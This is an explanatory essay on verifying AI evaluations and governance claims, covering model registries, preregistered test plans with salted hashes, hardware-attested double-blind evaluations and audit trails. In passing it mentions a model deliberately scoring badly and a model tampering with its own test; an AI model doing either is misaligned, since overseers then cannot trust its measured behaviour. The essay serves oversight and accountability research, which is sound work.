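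Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. The registration is most likely to be accurate at that point, because the developer knows how much computation it used and what its tests found. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if its developers lose control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. Their rule also would not cover a model that a company used only internally. They would like governments to eventually be able to see how models are being developed, but think this needs far more staff and cooperation than exist.

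After that, developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To save paperwork, they could group similar models into a family and file full details only for its most capable members. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, computation or training data. If the best model in a family took 2 × 10^26 operations, a version that took 2.3 × 10^26 would need only its name recorded, while one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need the full filing. Read literally, the rule would let a developer avoid full filings by increasing size in small steps. Three increases of 19% would make a model about 69% larger (1.19 × 1.19 × 1.19 ≈ 1.69) without triggering one. The twice-yearly updates, and a rule that a version deployed more than two years after the first registration starts a new family, would limit this somewhat.

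### Certificates again

Like the Carnegie commentary, the design relies mainly on customers for enforcement. Anyone who used a qualifying model would have to verify that it was registered, and McKernon and colleagues expect this rule to work best between businesses. Prosecuting every member of the public who chats with an unregistered model would make little sense, but a phone maker that built one into its products would risk a large fine, so it would demand guarantees from the developer. Fines on developers themselves, set as a share of annual turnover or a daily sum, are a secondary measure.

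Customers could check a public search page that shows only whether a model is registered. Developers could also display a stamp backed by a digital certificate, which McKernon and colleagues compare to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. That web certificate system failed at DigiNotar. The search page would provide part of what CT later added to it, since a stamp for a model missing from the page would look suspicious. But if an official backdated an entry after an accident, the page would show the new date.

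McKernon and colleagues draw on registries in older industries. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food plants, drugs and medical devices, and gives each type of device an identifier. Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies file safety data on chemicals that they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission registers products that contain nuclear material, and the Federal Select Agent Program registers organisations that handle certain dangerous substances.

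These precedents support the general case for a registry, but several are stricter than the proposed AI version. Drug makers file before clinical trials begin and pesticide makers before they start manufacturing, whereas AI developers would file just before release. Inspectors confirm what organisations tell the Select Agent Program, and officials check the backgrounds of key staff. An AI registry would at first rely almost entirely on what developers report. McKernon and colleagues cite Volkswagen's $4.3 billion fine as a precedent for penalties, but the case also shows that filings can be badly wrong, since the company had installed software that cheated on emissions tests.

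### Who should see which information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report different information to different groups, because a simple choice between government and the public is too coarse. Hadfield and staff of Google DeepMind were among the co-authors. Only governments would learn how a developer trains its models, what it is training now and where it expects people to use its models. Governments, other developers and selected independent experts would learn about risks and harms, including test results, accidents and near misses, and about the safeguards against them.

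For cybersecurity, this means a list of training datasets or data centre locations goes only to the government, while a report that an intruder accessed a model's weights goes to all three groups. Some information is hard to classify. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, and Kolt and colleagues leave open whether competitors should be told about it.

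Developers would receive reports only if they contributed some. This gives each company a reason to join but not much reason to be thorough, since a company that reported its minor incidents and hid its worst would still receive everyone else's reports. Kolt and colleagues list deliberate misreporting among the main obstacles. To deter it, they suggest legal penalties and approved auditors, along with some protection from lawsuits for companies that report in good faith. They also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. The same objection applies to the McKernon registry, which requires companies to file the tests they ran but doesn't require them to run any.

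Set against CT's six features, the three designs look like this.

| Feature of CT | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only with proofs | No | No | No |
| Readable by anyone | No, government only | Only whether a model is registered | No, but experts and contributing developers see risks and safeguards |
| Signed receipt before use | Evidence of registration on request | Certificate and identifier before public release | No, and the timing of reports is open |
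| Relying parties refuse what is not logged | Yes, by law | Yes, by law, mainly businesses | No, though companies that don't contribute receive nothing |
| Monitors with their own reason to look | Hardly, customers can check only that a registration exists | Hardly, for the same reason | Partly, rival developers want to learn of dangers |
| Several independent logs or witnesses | No | No, though national registries could share information | No |

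The strongest point of the first two proposals is the legal ban on using unregistered models, because it addresses completeness, which hashing cannot ensure. Their weakest point is that nobody outside the government could detect an error in a filing or an alteration by the office.

McKernon and colleagues still have serious reasons for secrecy. Public test results could show a criminal what a model can help with, and the names of people with access to the weights would help a spy. Governments also leak data, and McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They also argue that a private registry would be easier to set up because it would face less public scrutiny. This is probably true, but public scrutiny exposed the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare had missed.

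The hashes that would protect a company's confidential safety decisions could also protect these filings, though none of the three groups proposes this. If the office put a hash of each filing in a public log, neither the office nor the company could later change the filing without detection.

### Selective reporting and the clinical-trial remedy

Even an accurate entry can mislead if the developer chose which test results to put in it. If a developer tries a test under 20 different settings, and chance alone gives each one a 5% probability of clearing the bar, the probability that at least one clears it is

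1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A company can try 20 settings and report only the one that worked without stating anything false, and readers have no way to know about the other 19 attempts.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well. The reports that the largest developers publish with their models contain very little about why they chose particular tests, or whether they ran others and left them out. Carro and colleagues compare this to medicine, where drug developers often hid evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to preregister clinical trials, which means registering the methods and analysis plan, and getting them approved, before the trial starts. Researchers in psychology and other sciences also preregister studies, by uploading a plan to a repository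 that records the time. They often keep the plan hidden until publication, when readers can compare it with what the researchers did. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

Carro and colleagues adapt preregistration to AI in a six-phase protocol. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and write a project plan, then register all three, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. Only then do they collect and analyse the data. At the end, they register a full report that explains every departure from the plan.

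An evaluator might run the test first and "preregister" it afterwards. Carro and colleagues reply that a public plan attracts comments, and that someone who has already finished the work can't easily adopt changes that an overseer or auditor asks for. This reply is sensible where a reviewer has power over the plan, but weak where the plan is private. They illustrate the protocol with one hypothetical case and five existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards, so the examples can't show whether the protocol reduces selective reporting.

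Some AI researchers do preregister their studies. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute says it does. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent what AI can do, has a plan on the Open Science Framework, which is a public repository, and lists its deviations from that plan. The repository's timestamp is earlier than the manuscript's release, which is useful, but only a timestamp from before the researchers looked at their data would rule out a plan fitted to the results.

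Published plans are very rare across AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public site that gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests. Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistration, but the field was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. The site draws on leaderboards and other existing sources that may not have collected such links, so some benchmarks may have had plans that these records don't show.

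Ghosh and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings on average and developers 0.0%. Only 1.8% of all model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

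The framework behind the site covers preregistration of a test's design, commitments made before a run, pilot runs and logs of the run itself. Ghosh and colleagues built only part of this into the site. They expected evaluators to ignore a long form, so they left out decisions that normally leave no published trace, such as pilot runs and commitments to a protocol, and they point to separate preregistration systems for these. This is a reasonable way to get people to use the site, but it leaves out unreported runs. The site shows gaps but gives no grades and imposes no other penalty. According to the EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers that runs the site, anyone can flag an error and the site keeps versions of the corrections.

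### Twelve plans and five results

A developer may not want to publish its evaluation plans in advance, because a plan to test for help with a particular weapon is itself sensitive. It can publish hashes of the plans instead. Suppose a developer writes twelve plans, each naming the model, the test, the settings and the result that would count as a pass. On 1 March it publishes only the twelve hashes. In June it reports five results and releases the five plans behind them. Readers can hash each plan, find the value among the twelve, and know that the developer didn't change the pass criterion after seeing the score.

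Plain hashes would give the plans away, however. Evaluation plans follow a pattern, so a rival can guess them. With 635 benchmarks, 101 possible pass marks from 0% to 100% and ten versions of the model, there are 635 × 101 × 10 = 641,350 combinations. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for matches among the twelve. To prevent this, the developer adds a salt, a long random string, to each plan before hashing it:

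```
published value = hash( salt + plan )
```

With a random 32-byte salt, the rival would have to guess both the plan and one of 2^256 possible salts. The developer releases the salt with the plan in June. Each plan needs its own salt, because if all twelve shared one, releasing it with the first result would let the rival go back to guessing the other seven plans. The salts should also have a fixed length. Otherwise, the developer might later claim that some of the plan's characters where the two meet belonged to the salt.

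In June readers see twelve hashes and five plans. They know the developer hasn't revealed seven plans, but not whether those tests failed, are still running or never took place. If they ask, the developer could show the seven to an auditor in confidence. It couldn't substitute more flattering plans, because their hashes wouldn't match. But it could make the gaps hard to interpret by publishing hundreds of hashes of meaningless plans. It could also register the same test three times, with pass marks of 80%, 85% and 90%, and reveal only the plan with the highest mark it met. Readers can guard against this only by asking for an explanation of every hash whose plan hasn't been revealed.

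This assumes that the twelve hashes stay published. If they are on the developer's own website, the developer can delete seven in May and report five out of five. A transparency log would expose the deletion, because the missing entries would break its consistency proofs, provided that someone has kept an earlier tree head.

A thirteenth evaluation that the developer never registered would leave no trace in these records. The log would still be valid, the five plans would still match, and the number of gaps would still be seven. A rule like Chrome's would help less here than it does with certificates, because an attacker has to show a false certificate to a browser to gain anything from it, while a developer gains by keeping a bad test result hidden. Regulators and journals could refuse good results that lacked a registered plan, but they would never receive the bad ones. The developer could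 even use the thirteenth run as a rehearsal, and register the same test only if it expected to pass.

To find such a run, someone such as an auditor or outside tester must be able to see the developer's computers or control access to the model. Hardware that attests to each run, covered in a later section, helps only with runs on that hardware.

### A preregistration scheme that works but has few users

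At least one working tool, falsify, does most of this for AI evaluations. It handles evaluation plans written in an open format called PRML. A plan has nine fields, including the measure, the pass mark, a hash of the test data and the random seed. falsify puts the plan into a standard form and hashes it. The developer can then get a signed timestamp from an independent authority and an entry in Rekor, a public transparency log built for software signatures. A sealed mode publishes the hash and the timestamps but not the plan.

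In falsify's demonstration, a plan requires accuracy of at least 0.85 and the model scores 0.934, so the program reports a pass. When someone lowers the required accuracy to 0.80, the hash no longer matches and the program reports tampering, even though the model would have passed either way. According to the documentation, a receipt shows only that the plan existed by a certain time, not that the run came later or that the reported score is true.

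The run needs its own record. Inspect, a widely used evaluation program published by the UK's AI Security Institute, keeps detailed logs. These logs cover what happened in the run but not what the evaluator promised beforehand, according to falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*. The integration checks the log against the registered plan. A standard way to tie a plan to evidence from its run is still unfinished. The developer priced that work at $13,000 in a funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*.

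In October 2026 the project used the scheme to test how well SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text, survives attempts to remove it. The project set and timestamped six pass marks on 11 October, before the main run. The model met 8 of the 12 outcomes and missed 4, and falsify's page lists all 12 along with every output. Preregistration should report failures this openly, but the project was demonstrating its own tool and had no product that bad results could harm.

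Hardly anyone besides its developer uses PRML, and the developer puts adoption at "close to zero" in the appeal. One person wrote the specification and all four implementations, so their agreement is weak evidence against hidden mistakes. A second appeal, Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, asks for money for an outside expert to try to break it. The expert would check, among other things, whether someone could open one sealed hash as two different plans. In that appeal, the developer worries that PRML might pass the review and still have no other users.

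PRML has more of CT's features than any of the model registries above. It can use a public append-only log with proofs, developers can obtain a receipt before the run, and a third party provides the timestamp. But nobody rejects results that lack a receipt. PRML's developer will stop active development if, by 1 February 2027, no organisation requires a receipt to accept an evaluation, no paid contract has closed, and no evaluation program has built PRML in as an option.

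The appeal's original test was adoption by an evaluation program by 1 December 2026. In August the developer moved the date, widened the criteria and added a note saying so. Without the note, a new reader would have had no reason to suspect that the test had changed, which is a fair argument for the tool.

There is some evidence of this need. The developer read all 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule separating good results from bad ones in only three. The developer has an interest in the result, but the project has published its judgement on each document so that others can dispute it. The best objection the developer has heard came from an assurance firm, which said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. When a client and an outside tester both hold a copy of the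 plan, neither can secretly change it, so a public hash adds little for them. A hash is more useful to readers outside the contract, but few of them have asked for one so far.

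## Evaluations run in protected hardware

Some processors can provide evidence that a reported score is true, which a receipt for a preregistered plan does not. These processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps data secret from the machine's owner and can prove which program it runs. If an evaluator runs a test there, the hardware can sign the score.

A TEE can also protect the evaluator's test questions. Developers guard their models' weights, and evaluators have reason to guard their questions, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer or more capable. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and can't check whether the developer keeps them, even if it promises not to. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that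 outside evaluation needs privacy for both parties, and that existing methods protected the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

### How a processor proves what it runs

An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, of which program ran and on which inputs. It depends on secret numbers that the maker burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the rest of the process, which goes roughly as follows:

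1. When the TEE starts, it measures its software, which means hashing it. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so the measurements cover everything from the firmware to the evaluation program.
2. The TEE creates a new pair of keys for the session. The private key never leaves its protected memory.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the session's public key and a random number that the remote party has just sent.
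4. The remote party checks that the signature leads back to the maker's certificate, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurements match the program it expects.
5. Only then does it encrypt its secrets for the session's key and send them.

The random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an old report after changing the software. The session key stops the owner from showing a genuine report from one machine while collecting the secrets on another.

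A measurement is of little use until someone can link the hash to a particular program. Ideally the software has a reproducible build, so that anyone can compile the public source code and get exactly the same file. One honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build, the remote party knows that the TEE runs some fixed program, but not which one.

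The program also has to be trustworthy. If an administrator can log in remotely and change the code after the measurement, the signed hash will still describe the old version. Software for a TEE therefore leaves out remote login and strictly limits what it can send out.

The remote party no longer has to trust the machine's owner alone, but it must trust the chip maker. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, and anyone who stole the maker's signing keys could vouch for a fake chip, much as DigiNotar's intruder could vouch for a fake website. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would normally require the maker to collude with the cloud company that owns the machine. But an owner with physical access may not need the maker's help. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop summary on verifying AI development, warns that TEEs typically offer limited protection against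 sophisticated physical attacks, so they also need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.

### Three protocols and a log

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation system built on this hardware. The system is meant to let users check that the model answering them is the one that was audited, while keeping the developer's weights and the auditor's test secret. The auditor first agrees on the test's code and data with a regulator. The system then uses three protocols, each of which starts a fresh TEE and attests to it as described above.

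| Protocol | What goes into the TEE | What the attestation binds together | Role of the transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The full model | Hashes of the full model and of a smaller version made from it | Receives the attestation |
| Audit | The model, and the auditor's code and data | Hashes of the model and the test, and the score | Receives the score and the attestation |
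| Inference | The model and a user's question | Hash of the model, the question, the answer and the audit score | Supplies the earlier attestations |

Large models may not fit into a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the first protocol shrinks the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The attestation proves that the small model came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the small model can stand in for an audit of the large one, but this needs separate evidence that the two models behave alike, which a signature can't provide.

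In the audit protocol, the developer and the auditor each check the TEE and send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases a single overall score. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation covers this score, but the pseudocode in their appendix signs only the hashes of the model and the test. This looks like a slip, but it matters because someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation if the signed data didn't include the original.

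The inference protocol links the evaluation result to the answers users receive. The TEE downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own report, then shuts down if the developer loads a model with a different hash. The user receives an attestation with each answer. If an answer turns out to be dangerous, the user can show a regulator exactly which model gave it and what score that model had. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use after a self-driving car accident, where the operator could prove in court that the model driving the car had been audited.

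An attestation would be valid without a log, because anyone with a copy can check the signature. The log would make the results public and let users check that they all see the same ones. Schnabl and colleagues would also publish the TEE's base software so that anyone can rebuild it, as Apple does for its AI servers. They don't settle who would run the log or how users would detect a split view. They also leave attacks that only block messages out of scope, although the machine's owner could cut its connection before a bad score reached the log. The auditor would notice because it took part in the run, but the public wouldn't.

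If the log shows that a model scored 92% on a test, and the hardware is sound, then a model with the recorded hash did score 92% when the recorded program ran on the recorded data. None of the registries or preregistration tools can establish this.

Whether 92% is reassuring depends on the test, which outsiders can't read. Small choices in how a test is run can also change the score considerably. When Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, Meta's freely downloadable model, on a general-knowledge test called MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 58.9%. They cite a published score of 66.7% with five examples and attribute the difference to prompting. A TEE could attest to either score, or to the score of a model that deliberately did badly.

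An attestation also cannot rule out other tests. Trask and colleagues cite research on a public leaderboard where one developer tried 27 private versions of its model and published the best. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta. If all 27 versions had run in TEEs, Meta would have had 27 valid attestations and could still have shown only one.

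### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system with Amazon's TEE, which has no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. They gave 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits per weight. For comparison, they ran the same model outside the TEE on the same number of processor cores and on twice as many, and ran a 16-bit version on a GPU.

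| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of a CPU, or ordinary processor, and 21.7 times that of a GPU. Both figures seem to describe the TEE, but the prices show that the second compares an unprotected CPU with a GPU:

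```
TEE against plain CPU:    5.80 / 2.61 ≈  2.2
plain CPU against GPU:    2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7
TEE against GPU:          5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48
```

Moving an evaluation from a GPU into this TEE therefore made it about 48 times as expensive. Producing 100,000 tokens would take around 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Most of the increase comes from giving up the GPU. The TEE was only about 10% slower than the same four cores without protection, and it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine, whose other cores it couldn't use.

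The benchmark scores look reasonable for such a small model. With 500 questions, chance could easily explain the differences among the three CPU versions on MMLU. The larger gap between the TEE and the GPU is probably due more to quantisation and other settings than to the protection, since the unprotected CPU versions scored no better than the TEE. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because leaving out answers that the program couldn't parse raises the TEE's score to 57.4%, and the paper gives a second GPU score of 54.6% without making clear how it relates to the first. On toxic replies, the TEE and the GPU differed by about one reply in 500.

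Schnabl and colleagues estimated that GPUs with their own TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements are much lower. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), from the hosting company Tinfoil, reports tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on Tinfoil's service. The tests used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Switching on the protection made ordinary use 6.7% slower. The slowdown was 33.4% with a tool attached that copies out the model's internal activity, which some auditors want to examine.

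The extra delay arises between the processor and the GPU, because the TEE has to encrypt whatever passes between them. The GPU itself computes at nearly full speed. Normally it replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, so it needs few instructions from the processor. The inspection tool doesn't work with recordings, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token. In runs that separated the causes, working without recordings raised the overhead of protection from 11.1% to 33.1%, and adding the tool raised it to 38.3%. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid some of this overhead by recording the parts of the model that the auditor isn't inspecting.

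Tinfoil sells this kind of hosting and has an interest in reporting low figures, but its table shows where the time is spent, and its test used a model roughly 90 times the size of the Llama model. These percentages compare a protected GPU with an unprotected one, so the earlier figure to compare them with is 2.2 times, not 48. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically unsuited to running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes.

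### The double-blind pilot

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, which makes software for working with other people's private data, tried a small evaluation in a TEE with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. MINT Research reports that transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds. Both the model and the data were public, so the trial tested the procedure without risking anyone's secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not meet the main goal of protecting two organisations' real assets.

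On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation with real assets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap by Google's standards, and it ran on a single GPU in Google's cloud.

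AVERI and Singapore's institute each evaluated Gemini. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google wasn't supposed to see the prompts or the answers. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

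Each party's code can contain trade secrets, so it needed protection as well as the weights and the prompts. Google had to supply the program that runs Gemini, but an evaluator can hardly approve a program it can't read. OpenMined's software lets each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list. The list includes harmless operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing on it can send data out of the TEE. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't leak the prompts, whatever else it does. The TEE runs the evaluation only after both parties have approved it.

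The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Gemini relied on Google's own operations, and rewriting it to use only open ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the list. The operating system's source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but they can't reproduce an individual build, because each one needs private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

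These limits are serious because a TEE is meant to protect its users from the owner of the machine. Here Google owned the machine, supplied the uninspected code and verified the attestation, and the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google. According to the announcement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but evaluators still have to take part of that on trust. The arrangement protects much better against accidents. Prompts that reach a developer's ordinary servers can end up in training data through carelessness, whereas here someone at Google would have had to break the protection on purpose.

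Trask and colleagues also speculate that a TEE could stop a model that tampered with its own test, because the hash would no longer match. This would work only if the TEE kept measuring its software during the run, since a hash taken at the start doesn't change when someone alters the program later. That is why Trask and colleagues want remote login disabled.

The technical report shows that the system ran with two organisations' real secrets, but it contains no safety scores. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report. The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, a figure from Nvidia, not the pilot. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. That seems plausible for a first attempt, although repeated evaluations could reuse much of the work.

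The technical report does not mention a public log. The evaluators checked attestations before sending their prompts, but outsiders have no published record they can use to check the model, the test or the result. Publishing salted hashes of the model and the prompts along with the attestation would not have exposed either side's secrets. For the public, the pilot is evidence that the method works on a real commercial model, but not evidence about whether that model is safe.

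Medical researchers face a similar problem, since hospitals can't hand over patient records and companies don't want to hand over their models. In the same month, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a service for them that evaluates medical models on patient data inside TEEs, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*.

### Tang's model hashes and delayed disclosure

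A day after the announcement, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a way for the public to eventually check such evaluations. *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that a company can change the model behind a name like "Model 4.5" from one day to the next, and users can't tell whether they are using the version that was tested for safety. Transcripts of the tests may also be incomplete.

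First, a developer would include a hash of each released version in the model's name. Second, it would run the tests for its safety report inside a TEE and keep a permanent record that includes complete transcripts, input hashes and the attestation. Third, it would place a copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. This might happen once freely available models exceed it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then hash the model, rerun the transcripts and check whether the results match the record.

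Users can't check the hash at first because they don't have the model. Tang wants models to run deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same output. Users could then save a few answers and ask the same questions again a month later. A different answer would suggest that something had changed, though an identical one would be weak evidence that nothing had. After the model is released, users could run the saved questions on it and compare the answers to check whether the company had served them that model.

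The proposal's main strength is that a developer who publishes a false hash or an edited transcript has to expect exposure. That threat works only if disclosure happens. Companies may resist giving up weights that still have commercial value, and Tang does not say who would hold the copy or decide whether the condition had been met. The disclosure would also come too late to prevent any harm from the model, and the transcripts would cover only the runs the developer recorded.

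Neither Tang's proposal nor the pilot comes as close to CT as Attestable Audits does.

| Feature of CT | Attestable Audits | Double-blind pilot | Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only with proofs | Yes, in the design | No | A permanent record, by a method left open |
| Readable by anyone | Scores and hashes, but not tests or weights | No | Hashes at release, the model later |
| Signed receipt before use | Attested score before users send questions | Attestation before evaluators send prompts, but no log entry | Hash at release, but no receipt from a log |
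| Relying parties refuse what is not logged | Yes, the TEE rejects a model that doesn't match its audit | No | No |
| Monitors with their own reason to look | Partly, users can keep signed answers as evidence | No | Partly, users can check saved answers after disclosure |
| Several independent logs or witnesses | No | No | No |

The fourth feature blocks an unaudited model only if the developer has chosen to serve its model through a TEE. Users would have to insist on this, or a law would have to require it, because developers could simply keep using ordinary servers.

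### Checking without a trusted chip maker

Repeating the evaluation on several chip makers' hardware reduces dependence on any one maker and lets readers choose which attestation to believe. A false score would then require compromising every maker's hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the chip maker, and Tang suggests using them until the model is disclosed. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. A model produces an answer through a very long series of additions and multiplications, and the developer computes a proof that every step was correct for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. A developer that used another model would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

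According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. Researchers have been reducing this overhead over the past two years, and the summary describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Anthropic has committed to prototyping a technique with a similar purpose, which would tie each output to a particular set of weights.

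Even a fast proof would not replace a double-blind evaluation, because the developer usually runs the model and computes the proof itself, so it has to see the evaluator's questions. The proof protects the weights and shows that the model produced the answer. A TEE can do both and also keep the test secret from the developer.

Recomputation is simpler. Someone runs a sample of the recorded questions through the model again and compares the answers. But the same model doesn't always give the same output, partly because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. At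 the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes these problems.

Recomputation also needs a full record of questions and answers to sample from, just as Shavit's inspectors need a full list of chips. The checker needs the weights too. A developer that won't share them could allow the check inside a TEE, but the checker would again have to trust the chip maker. Under Tang's plan, anyone could do the check after disclosure without the developer's permission.

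The hardest case is a government that owns the data centre and wants to deceive other governments about what happens there. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware inside such a data centre would probably not be enough on their own. Researchers are therefore also studying sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity. These sensors provide much less detailed information, which could make them more acceptable to governments with secrets to protect. They might show that a data centre was training a model when the government had promised it wouldn't, but they couldn't confirm a test score.

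## Prototype logs of development decisions and agent actions

Protected hardware can sign a test score, but people decide what to do about it, and they may hold the model back or release it before a test is complete. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents the fullest design for recording such decisions. Its example is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who approved it. In many companies, someone would have to piece this together from test software, configuration files and emails.

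### What the trail records

The proposed trail covers a model's whole life and combines technical facts with people's decisions at each stage.

| Stage | Technical facts | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | Data sources and filtering, training settings, test results | Starting a large run, exceptions for particular data, release |
| Choosing a model to build on | Name, version, supplier, licence | Who is responsible, intended and excluded uses |
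| Adapting and testing it | Fine-tuning data, human feedback, prompts, test results and their scope | Release, with any conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Version, settings, safety filters, share of users | Going live, who may change or withdraw the model |
| Operation | Usage, repeated tests, incidents | Response to incidents, approval of updates |

Each decision has its own entry. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation, as Ojewale and colleagues use the term, is a person's formal statement, for example that a licence allows the planned use, and is unrelated to hardware attestation. A decision entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the models or deployments covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

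The system has three layers. In the capture layer, small add-ons to the training, testing and deployment software write technical entries automatically, while staff enter decisions by hand. The store layer keeps all entries in one append-only log. The use layer gives auditors tools to check the log's hashes and find every entry about a particular model. A supplier that won't show its log to a customer can provide signed references to particular entries, with hashes of the relevant files.

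Every entry has the same basic fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, the previous entry's hash, the entry's own hash and an optional signature.

### A release with a waived test

Suppose a developer's rules require a complete cyberattack test before release. Its log might contain these entries, shown here without their hashes:

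| Entry | Time | Type | Actor | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2 March, 09:10 | Evaluation | Test program | Biology test complete, result below the limit |
| 39 | 2 March, 17:45 | Evaluation | Test program | Cyberattack test stopped after 60 of 150 tasks |
| 40 | 3 March, 11:20 | RiskWaiver | Head of safety | Release may go ahead without the other 90 tasks, to at most 5% of users, until 17 March. Reason: outage at the test supplier |
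| 41 | 3 March, 15:00 | Approval | Release committee | Release on the terms of entry 40 |
| 42 | 4 March, 08:00 | DeploymentCompleted | Deployment system | 5% of users |
| 57 | 12 March, 08:00 | RolloutChanged | Deployment system | 100% of users |

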